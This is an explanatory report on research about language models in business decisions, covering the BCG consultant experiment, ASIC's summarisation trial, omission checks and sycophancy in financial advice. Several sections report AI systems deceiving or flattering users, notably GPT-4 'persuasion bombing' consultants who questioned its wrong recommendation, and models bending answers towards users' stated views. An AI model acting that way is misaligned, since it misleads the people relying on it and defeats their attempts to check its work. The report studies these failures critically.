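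BCG consultants and business students rated each note for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness without knowing which brand was correct. Notes written with GPT-4 scored higher, even when they recommended the wrong brand.

Among consultants without AI, wrong notes averaged 5.3 out of 10 and right notes 6.0, so even there readers would have had little basis for telling them apart. GPT-4 raised the score of wrong notes by about 1.4 points for trained consultants and 1.8 for untrained ones, after adjusting for their backgrounds and earlier work. A typical wrong note written with GPT-4 therefore scored about 7, one point more than a typical right note written without it. These are rough estimates, because only 20 people in the group without AI got the answer wrong. Still, a chief executive choosing the more convincing of a wrong note written with GPT-4 and a right note written without it would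 often have invested in the wrong brand.

Many of the consultants told BCG in informal conversations afterwards that they too had found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. They had the interviews to compare it with, whereas the chief executive would normally have had only the note.

### The product task, on which GPT-4 helped

The other 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe. They answered up to 18 questions, from listing ten ideas for a neglected market to writing a press release. Graders scored their work out of 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the training averaged 5.9. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed about 12% more questions and worked about 25% faster.

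Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between tasks on which AI helps and tasks on which it does harm a "jagged technological frontier". Both tasks in the experiment were normal work for these consultants and about equally hard for them, so difficulty did not indicate where GPT-4 would fail. The right way to use GPT-4's output also differed between the tasks. BCG found that consultants' final texts on the shoe questions tended to rank lower the further they departed from GPT-4's draft. On the brand question, however, the consultants who accepted GPT-4's first answer were wrong.

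The two results are hard to compare because the brand question had a designated correct answer, while the shoe questions had only ratings. The Kleding notes show that GPT-4 could raise ratings without improving the decision, so some of the gain on the shoe task might have come from more polished writing. The team partly checked this by asking design students with footwear experience to grade the work again, and their grades showed an even larger benefit. When such graders judged individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, the gain was 12% to 14%, compared with about 30% to 34% in the main ratings. Nobody made or sold the shoes, so a weak product idea with a good press release could still have scored well.

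### Asking GPT-4 to check its own answer

Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues used logs of the conversations about the Kleding brands to study what happened when some consultants challenged GPT-4. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the research involved 244 consultants, the same number as in the two GPT-4 groups combined. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, says the researchers analysed 72 who tried to validate the model's output. If no others tried, about 70% of the consultants never questioned an answer that was probably wrong.

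The 72 consultants mostly checked GPT-4's answer inside the chat, by asking it to clarify or justify its recommendation, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing with it. The style of its replies tended to change as the consultants persisted, but the recommendation stayed the same. At first it supplied more statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that much of this material was unrequested and that there was enough of it to overwhelm the reader. If a consultant pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After more questions, they combined claims of credibility, restated arguments and friendly talk about what "we" could achieve.

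Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". Some GPT-4 replies could easily have passed for honest checking. For instance, GPT-4 would set out its calculations step by step, or admit an error and describe it as minor. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

The name implies a purpose that the conversations can't establish. One of the researchers told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for adoption and stickiness. But the behaviour could also result from how a language model works. It generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own first answer, and a request to justify that answer is a request for more arguments in its favour. Downes (2026) similarly argues that the model imitated how people respond when told to validate their answer.

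Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, which is fair. He is less convincing when he doubts that the case has a correct answer. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% picked the same brand out of three, so the evidence must have pointed fairly clearly towards it. But the answer is correct by the standards of the consultants who wrote and marked the case, and no real company tested it by investing in a brand.

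The consultants who questioned GPT-4 were also not randomly selected. They may have been more suspicious or more confused from the start, so their results can't show whether questioning it made anyone's final answer worse. A stronger conclusion is that a check is useful only if a wrong answer is much more likely to fail it than a right one.

Suppose an analyst thinks a recommendation has a 60% chance of being right and asks the model to confirm it. If the model stands by 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, its confirmation raises the chance to

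0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85) ≈ 63%.

The analyst has learned almost nothing, however good the explanation was. If the analyst rereads the interviews instead, and that check also passes 95% of right recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones, a recommendation that passes has an 83% chance of being right.

A model that gives way under pressure would be no better as a check than one that holds its ground if it abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. In tests, Allen and Peterson found that models do fail in this opposite way, shifting their conclusions towards what the user seemed to want. In both cases the reply depends too much on the conversation and too little on the evidence, so Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat.

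One of them goes further and tells Walsh that the whole human-in-the-loop approach is compromised. The experiment doesn't support that claim, since about two-thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand. It does suggest that a company shouldn't count a few follow-up questions to the same model as a review.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Kleding case with a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the original gap has closed. It has probably narrowed, because many newer models reason at length before they answer, which is roughly what BCG says a consultant had to prompt GPT-4 to do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also write that a new release can bring any given task within AI's abilities.

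The closest recent evidence, from the tests of company records, is mixed. Gruenbaum and colleagues' question about a customer's discount is structured much like the Kleding case, and agents using recent models usually got it wrong. But those agents had to find the decisive sales call themselves, while GPT-4 was given the interviews. GPT-5.6 Sol also lost marks in Jeong and colleagues' test even when it had the right documents. None of these tests involved a strategic recommendation or a comparison with consultants.

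There is even less evidence on deference to AI. To repeat that part of the experiment, researchers would need a new case that a current model gets wrong and most professionals get right without AI. Executives who forecast Nvidia's share price with ChatGPT also used AI advice, but they had no file containing evidence that could settle the question.

Better models could make AI worthwhile even if people deferred to it just as much. Suppose consultants working alone are wrong on 15.5% of cases, as they were on Kleding. With AI, suppose they are wrong on 5% of the cases the model gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. Consultants would then make as many errors with AI as without it if the model were wrong on about 35% of cases. If the model were wrong on only 10%, consultants with AI would be wrong on 8% of cases, about half as many as without it.

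The 35% comes from people using GPT-4 in 2023 and might change. A consultant who has seen a model get the last 30 cases right has less reason to check the interview notes on the next one. If people were wrong on 80% of the cases that the model got wrong, the error rate with AI would be 12.5%, still lower than without it. But nearly two-thirds of those errors would be model mistakes that someone passed on despite having the evidence to correct them.

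## Summarising long documents: the Australian regulator's trial and later tests

The consultants in the BCG experiment could have checked GPT-4's answer against the interview notes they had. People who ask for a summary usually want to avoid reading the original, so they are less likely to notice that something is missing. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, compared a language model with its own staff at summarising long documents, and the model did much worse. Later models write better summaries, but they still leave out important facts, and neither people nor software can easily check for these omissions.

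### The ASIC trial

Amazon Web Services ran the trial for ASIC between 15 January and 16 February 2024. It used five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. After trying several language models, the team chose Meta's Llama2-70B. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the team asked the model to summarise each submission, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and to include page numbers and context. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority did the same task with similar instructions.

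Five assessors from ASIC then scored the summaries on five criteria, each worth up to 15 points. Nobody told them that a machine had written any of the summaries, but *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reports that three said afterwards that they had suspected it. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives the scores for three of the criteria, and the rest follows from the totals.

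| Criterion | Staff | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency (out of 15) | 12 | 10 |
| Mentions of ASIC (out of 15) | 15 | 5 |
| Recommendations on conflicts of interest (out of 15) | 8 | 5 |
| Length, and references to more regulation (out of 30) | 26 | 15 |
| Total (out of 75) | 61 | 35 |

Llama 2 wrote almost as coherently as the staff but found far fewer mentions of ASIC. That criterion accounts for 10 points of the 26-point gap between them. Without it, the staff would still have led by 77% to 50%. The staff had a weakness too, scoring only 8 out of 15 for identifying recommendations.

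interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising public submissions* quotes the assessors' comments. One wrote that Llama 2 had missed much of the commentary about ASIC, including a passage under the heading "corporate regulator". An ASIC employee would know at once that this meant ASIC, while a model looking for the name might not. Another noted that it had missed references to outside documents containing recommendations.

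Llama 2's summaries also put emphasis in the wrong places. One opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not the focus of the submission or the inquiry. Another assessor expected a summary to cover the submission's 11 key points but did not find that level of detail. In one case, Llama 2 copied recommendations from an attachment and listed them as if they belonged to the submission itself.

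Some summaries also contained false statements, and the assessors found analysis that did not come from the document. They thought the summaries could create more work, because somebody would have to check the facts and because the originals sometimes presented the information better. Joe Longo, ASIC's chair, nevertheless told a Senate committee that the output "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". ASIC shelved the tool straight after the pilot, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*.

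The trial used a small sample of five documents, and the team had only a week to adjust the model and its prompts. ASIC stresses in its report that it tested one model at one point in time, and that several promising models came out during the trial (quoted at length in Johnson, 2024, *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI*). The scores therefore have little bearing on what a company should expect from a model in 2026.

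### Newer models and human writers

Models newer than Llama 2 still show the contrast between coherence and content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included very long documents, sets of several documents and texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing who or what had written it, and ranked the six summaries of each source.

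They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence. The models' summaries were also longer relative to the source, so lack of space doesn't explain why they were less informative.

Liu and colleagues tried more specific prompts and asked the models to reason step by step or correct their own drafts. The human summaries were still more informative and faithful each time. The gap widened when the team used newly written human summaries that could not have been in any model's training data.

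These gaps are fairly small on a five-point scale, and a rating for informativeness doesn't show which facts were missing. The human summaries were also carefully written reference texts, and a tired manager's notes might not have scored higher than GPT-5.4's summaries.

### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can report a finding but omit the conditions under which it holds. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives a business example in its instructions for writing test documents. The source document states that adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025, but the summary reports only that adoption rose 12%. A bank that read the summary might extend the service to corporate clients in Europe, whom the figure does not cover.

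Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without any quantity (such as "parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one under each prompt.

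| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made three of these four worse. Across all the models tested with it, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made the models more prone to it, but they didn't test this. With the randomness of the models' output at its lowest setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at a typical setting.

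For a human baseline, they used summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise research for other experts. These summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', but the ratio of frequencies is smaller. If experts generalised in 30% of summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 68%. Press officers and marketing staff, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than these experts.

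The method counts trivial changes along with serious ones. One listed error was a change from past to present tense, in a summary stating that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat. That change would mislead few readers. A summary by Llama 3.3 contained more serious changes. The original study found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim about safety.

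The percentages therefore show how often models broadened a claim, not how often this would have changed a decision. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Among those tested, newer models were not reliably better. On the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo generalised in 50% of the medical summaries, its successor ChatGPT-4o in 65% and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41%.

### Missing facts in medical summaries

Most careful counts of omissions come from medicine, where leaving out an allergy can be dangerous. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. In an earlier evaluation, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had invented statements.

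Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. For each summary, their software picked the ten sentences from the patient's notes that seemed most likely to be important omissions. Two clinicians judged these independently. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.8. They both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

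The true number of omissions could be higher, because the clinicians judged only ten candidate sentences per summary. To count every omission, they would have had to read about 580 sentences for each patient. The number could also be lower, because the study didn't include unimportant sentences as decoys to test how readily the clinicians would call them omissions.

The study also didn't test how much a doctor's own summary would have left out, which other evidence suggests could be quite a lot. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average per note was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. This was a strict standard, since a good note can leave out much of what was said,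 but a count of AI omissions alone doesn't show that a person would have omitted less.

### Why omissions are hard to check

Suppose a furniture retailer needs a warehouse for five years and asks a language model to summarise a 70-page lease. The summary reads: "The rent is $400,000 a year and cannot rise. The landlord insures the building. The tenant may sublet any part of it." All of this is true. The only other suitable warehouse costs $450,000 a year, so the retailer signs the lease to save $250,000 over the five years. But page 52 requires the tenant to replace the roof before leaving, which costs $900,000. The retailer pays $650,000 more than the other warehouse would have cost.

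The model had the whole lease and a neutral request, so neither a failed search nor a slanted question caused the mistake. As in the example of the supplier's emails, checking each sentence of the summary would reveal no error. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a missing fact leaves no text in the summary to inspect. To discover the roof clause, a colleague would have to read the lease, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

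Companies often ask a second language model to check the first one's work, but the second model has the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single planted error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. Eight designs of AI judge scored both notes. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. Guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the instructions, taking a vote among several answers and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable check.

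Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many specific ones helped. The judge listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

These improvements still leave most omissions undetected. Suppose 30 out of 100 summaries lack an important fact. The first version would flag about 11 of them, along with 4 complete summaries. It would pass the other 85, of which 19 would still lack an important fact. A summary that passed would have a 22% chance of an important omission, compared with 30% before the check.

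People may not have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A reviewer who knows the source well can notice a gap, as the retailer's colleague would have noticed the missing roof clause after reading the lease.

### Scoring omissions by importance

Counting missing facts gives the roof clause the same weight as the number of parking spaces, so Fox and colleagues graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. At first, two language models agreed on the grades barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18. A different pair of models, given written grading rules, reached 0.66. A clinician who had no part in the study later applied the rules to 12 findings, gave 9 the same grade and was one grade away on the other 3.

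MED-OMIT, an earlier method that Lin and colleagues describe, lists the facts from a doctor-patient conversation, finds those missing from the summary and weights each by how much it affects a simulated diagnosis. This approach is closer to what a business needs because it ties the score to a decision.

Lin and colleagues instead trained software on 3,500 hospital stays for which clinicians had written the summaries. To measure importance, the software ranks the sentences in a new patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to use them. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

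A company with years of board papers and the reports behind them could try something similar. But the software's top 100 sentences included only about half of those it should have ranked as important. Software trained this way will also tend to overlook whatever past authors overlooked. If nobody at the retailer had ever mentioned repair clauses in a summary, the software would learn to rank them as unimportant.

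Karkehabadi and colleagues test for one chosen fact at a time by changing it in the source. For the lease, they might change "the tenant must replace the roof" to "the landlord must replace the roof", leave the summary as it is and measure

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

where X is the original source, X′ is the altered one, and ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives each word or word fragment of the summary S. If the summary mentions the tenant's duty, it should become less probable after the change, so Δ should be large. If it never mentions the roof, Δ should be close to zero.

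They tried this on 80 pairs of summaries, mostly of meetings, in which one summary included a particular fact and the other omitted it. Given one summary of each kind at random, the method would identify the one with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that only read the text. However, rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the scores, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to between 59% and 62%. Somebody also has to choose which fact to check, so the method could not have alerted the retailer to a clause it didn't know about.

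A fact's importance also depends on the reader's decision. Two longer summaries of the lease could each cover nine of its ten main facts, with one leaving out the parking spaces and the other the roof. Both would have a recall of 90%, but leaving out the parking spaces costs the retailer nothing if it would have chosen the same warehouse anyway, while leaving out the roof costs it $650,000. If a new roof cost only $200,000, the lease would still be $50,000 cheaper than the alternative, and leaving out the clause would not have changed the decision. To judge how much the clause matters, a summariser needs to know the other warehouse's rent, which isn't in the lease.

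## Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price with ChatGPT

Nobody can check a forecast of next month's share price the way a colleague can check a lease summary against the full lease, because the price isn't known yet. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price before and after getting advice. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts and became less accurate, while those who talked to other participants lowered theirs and became more accurate.

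This is good evidence that the two kinds of advice pushed people in different directions, but much weaker evidence about which kind usually makes forecasts better.

### The experiment

The article's abstract reports nearly 300 participants, while Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports more than 300. Each participant looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then divided them at random. Some had a traditional discussion in small groups, without AI. The others consulted ChatGPT and were told not to talk to each other. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

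The two groups started with similar expectations. After the consultations, the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved significantly. Çelebi doesn't report the size of the errors, so the results don't show how much the loss of accuracy would have cost an investor.

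The researchers also treated a forecast with decimals, such as $142.37 instead of $142, as a sign of overconfidence. ChatGPT users became more likely to give one, while the discussion groups became less likely to. This is a rough measure, because someone may copy a decimal from ChatGPT's answer without feeling surer of it, and a group that has to agree on a number may round it. Asking people for a range and checking how often the price fell inside it would have measured confidence more directly.

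### What one share and one month can show

The experiment had about 300 forecasters but only one outcome to score them against. If the price ends up below most people's forecasts, anyone who raised their forecast looks worse and anyone who lowered it looks better.

Suppose everyone starts with a forecast of $140 and then makes the average change for their group. The starting price and the two outcomes in this table are invented.

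| Group | Revised forecast | Error if the price ends at $130 | Error if the price ends at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT | $145.11 | rises from $10 to $15.11 | falls from $10 to $4.89 |
| Talked to others | $137.80 | falls from $10 to $7.80 | rises from $10 to $12.20 |

If Nvidia's share price had jumped that month, the same conversations would have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. To solve this problem, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many shares over many months, including some when prices fell, rather than just add participants.

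The experiment, as Çelebi describes it, also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without ChatGPT or discussion. The $7.31 difference between the groups' average changes is therefore the effect of ChatGPT compared with discussion. ChatGPT accounts for the whole difference if people left alone would have lowered their forecasts by $2.20 anyway, and discussion accounts for all of it if they would have raised them by $5.11.

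Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with human discussion, which seems sensible, but nobody in the experiment did both. A group that started from ChatGPT's forecast might have corrected it or looked for reasons to agree with it.

### Why the forecasts rose

The researchers offer five explanations. ChatGPT may have projected Nvidia's past rise into the future. Its detailed, confident answers may have impressed the executives, much as GPT-4's reasoning impressed the BCG consultants. It also lacks the unease that people feel when they look at a soaring price. In the discussion groups, people heard other views and may have moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive. Finally, access to a powerful tool may have given executives the illusion that they knew everything relevant.

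The experiment did not vary these factors separately, so we can't tell from it which mattered. The first explanation is the easiest to test without the executives, because researchers can give a language model past returns and see how it uses them.

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rank the shares in 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the following week. GPT-4o received each share's returns for the previous 12 weeks, without the company's name.

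The team then estimated how much each past week affected the rankings:

forecast rank = γ + β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + ε,

where r₁ is the share's return in the latest week, r₂ its return in the week before, and so on. The ranks run from 1 to 10, with 10 the best, γ is a constant and ε is whatever past returns don't explain. A positive β₁ means that the forecaster ranked shares higher after a good week.

Both people's and GPT-4o's rankings had positive coefficients, with the largest (β₁) on the latest week. β₁ was about three times β₂ in people's rankings and more than ten times β₂ in GPT-4o's. Shares that had done well recently actually tended to do slightly worse the following week, so both sets of rankings tended to point in the wrong direction.

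GPT-4o also followed recent trends when it received price charts, which are closer to what the executives saw, instead of numbers. The team repeated the exercise with simulated contests based on market data from after the model's training ended, and got similar results.

In another test, GPT-4o forecast the direction of the whole market from 12 months of simulated returns. In some simulations, each month's return tended to resemble the previous month's, and in others, returns tended to reverse from one month to the next. A good forecaster would expect the latest move to continue in the first case and reverse in the second. GPT-4o gave the latest month's return almost the same positive weight in both, with a coefficient of 6.6 for the most persistent returns and 5.9 for those most prone to reverse.

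### Why people did not follow the trend as far

If people extrapolate too, the first explanation is incomplete without a reason why the discussion groups lowered their forecasts. Part of the reason may be that people and GPT-4o react differently to gains and losses. In the Forcerank contests, a fall in the latest week affected people's rankings almost twice as much as a rise of the same size. GPT-4o gave more weight to recent rises than to recent falls. For a share like Nvidia, which had been climbing, one would therefore expect GPT-4o to be more optimistic than people.

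This fits the experiment but doesn't prove that extrapolation caused the result. The ChatGPT model the executives used had no live market data, so it may not have had information about the latest rise unless they described it. It could also have drawn on information about Nvidia's business in its training data, whereas the shares in Chen and colleagues' test were anonymous.

General optimism could also have raised the forecasts. Given ten years of monthly returns for a share, GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.0% for the next month, although the average in the data it received was 1.38%. Compounded over a year, these rates come to about 27% and 18%. Fewer than 1% of its forecasts were negative. The shares returned 1.12% in the following month, but that figure is noisy, and its difference from the forecast was not statistically significant in this sample.

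Repeating the experiment with a share that has been falling would help to separate these causes. Executives using ChatGPT would probably lower their forecasts if it mainly extends trends, but still raise them if it is mainly optimistic.

### Ranges and extreme outcomes

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a low forecast, with a 10% chance that the actual return would be lower, and a high forecast, with a 10% chance that it would be higher. The range between them should contain 80% of actual returns.

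| Source of the range | Outcomes inside the 80% range |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 version of the study | 69% |
| Past returns of the same shares, 2025 version | 78% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 version | 77% |
| Past returns of the same shares, 2024 version | 79% |
| Chief financial officers, in an earlier survey | 36% |

GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow, but not nearly as narrow as the financial officers'. The 2024 version concluded that language models were better than people at gauging risk. The later version is more cautious because the ranges it reports contained fewer of the actual outcomes, and a simple calculation from past returns did clearly better.

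The comparison with financial officers is also uneven. According to Duke Fuqua's *Research: Corporate Executives Hugely Overconfident*, the officers forecast the stock market over a year, while GPT-4o forecast individual shares over a month and was given years of data. Chen and colleagues cite other work in which people did better when they could see past returns, so some of GPT-4o's advantage may have come from the data.

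About 19% of returns were above GPT-4o's high forecast and 11% were below its low one, when both figures should have been 10%. An investor who relied on its forecasts would expect too high an average return and underestimate the chance of an exceptionally good month.

### Instructions to avoid the bias

GPT-4o could presumably have described extrapolation bias if asked. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Green, one of the researchers, said that models show these biases even though they demonstrably "know" the concepts.

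General instructions to avoid human biases had little effect on the market forecasts. A prompt that summarised research on how investors extrapolate, and suggested considering whether the trend might reverse, reduced the coefficient on the latest month by about a third, from 9.17 to 6.21. An executive would have to know about this bias beforehand to write such a prompt.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave market forecasts similar to GPT-4o's, so asking a second model might not have exposed the error. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at analysing a series of returns before they answer. Language models have done well at some other kinds of forecast. In the Kickstarter tournament they worked from written descriptions, and Chen and colleagues cite studies in which they predicted daily returns from news headlines.

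### Loaded questions

ChatGPT's advice may also have depended on what each executive typed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a view the user has expressed, even when the evidence points elsewhere. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares "I think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" with the second sentence alone. The Nvidia question could take the same two forms:

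- **Loaded:** "Nvidia has been climbing for months and I think it will keep going. What will its share price be in a month?"
- **Neutral:** "What will Nvidia's share price be in a month?"

The loaded form of the question adds a fact and an opinion. The fact might reasonably change the answer, but the opinion isn't evidence about Nvidia unless the executive has some reason for it. To test the opinion's effect, the executive could ask again with the same fact but say "I think it will drop" instead. If the two answers differ by more than the model's answers to a repeated question normally do, the extra difference comes from the stated opinion.

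Small changes in grammar may also matter. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were considerably more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. Asking "Could Nvidia keep rising?" should therefore be safer than saying "I think Nvidia will keep rising."

One likely cause is the training developers use to make a model's answers match what people prefer, since people often prefer agreement. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traces an increase in sycophancy to this training.

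### Financial answers that fit the user's preferences

Zhao and colleagues, who work for the AI company Writer, tested eight models on financial questions with known answers. In one condition, the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed a wrong one. In another, the model received invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour, and this information pointed towards a wrong answer. As a control, the team also added neutral information.

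The table shows the share of correct answers on FinanceBench, one of the two sets of questions, for five of the models.

| Model | Question alone | With neutral information | User proposes a wrong answer | User's preferences favour a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 83% | 87% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 85% | 70% | 27% |
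| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 80% | 66% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 held up against outright contradiction but lost 38 percentage points when the user's preferences favoured another answer. It lost only four points with the neutral information, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. A manager who tests an assistant by arguing with it could therefore overestimate its independence.

GPT-5.2 acknowledged the influence of the user's preferences in only 26% of cases, and 76% of its wrong answers did not acknowledge it. Having another language model remove the biasing information beforehand raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49% to 67%, still well below the original 87%.

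These figures overstate the risk in everyday use, because the team wrote the preferences to conflict with the correct answers, and most real preferences would not. But an assistant that remembers its users can pick up a manager's preferences without the manager mentioning them, and asking a neutral question would not remove them. When the preferences came from such a memory, GPT-5.2 did much better, with 79% correct, while Gemini 3 Pro got 39%.

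Business advice can have the same problem. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models managers' instructions based on flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions and others accepted them.

Advice should sometimes change with the user, since a cautious investor and a bold one may need different portfolios. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested how strongly models respond to such differences by changing only a household's answer to a question about risk. Among households whose answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Averaged over all 800 households, the change was 10.5 to 16.3 points, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points from repeating the same prompt.

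People don't always answer questions about risk consistently. If someone ticks "average risk" one month and "above-average risk" the next, with the same income and savings, the recommended portfolio may change a lot for no good reason, though this isn't sycophancy in the sense of agreeing with a false claim.

### Sycophantic advice that still helped

A sycophantic answer doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including portfolio choice and stock-market forecasting. For each decision, people said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat, a comparison group that the Nvidia experiment lacked.

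The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people's choices moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the movement away from initial leanings, but it didn't make choices significantly more polarised than having no chat.

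The likely reason is that the chatbot's answers also contained useful facts and arguments that people had not considered. Of the 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

This makes sycophancy a less convincing explanation for the Nvidia result, but it doesn't contradict that result. A chatbot can bring people's forecasts closer together while making their average forecast less accurate. Suppose half the executives forecast $130 and half $150. After using ChatGPT, the first half forecast $142 and the second $148. The gap has shrunk from $20 to $6, while the average forecast has risen from $140 to $145. If the price then falls, the executives agree more closely than before, but their average forecast is further from the actual price.

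The executives' individual forecasts could show whether ChatGPT had agreed with each of them or had favoured a rising price whatever they thought. Those who started out pessimistic should have become more pessimistic if it had agreed with them, but should have raised their forecasts, like the others, if it had favoured a rise.

### The same strategy for every company

Language models can also give advice that depends too little on the situation. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested them on seven common business tensions, such as whether to compete through distinctive products or sell a standard product cheaply. The models mostly favoured offering distinctive products, using technology to assist workers instead of replacing them, and putting long-term goals ahead of short-term ones.

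The study covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and about 15,000 simulations, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The models often kept the same preferences when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. More detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. Supplying missing context may therefore not be enough, because the model may give it little weight.

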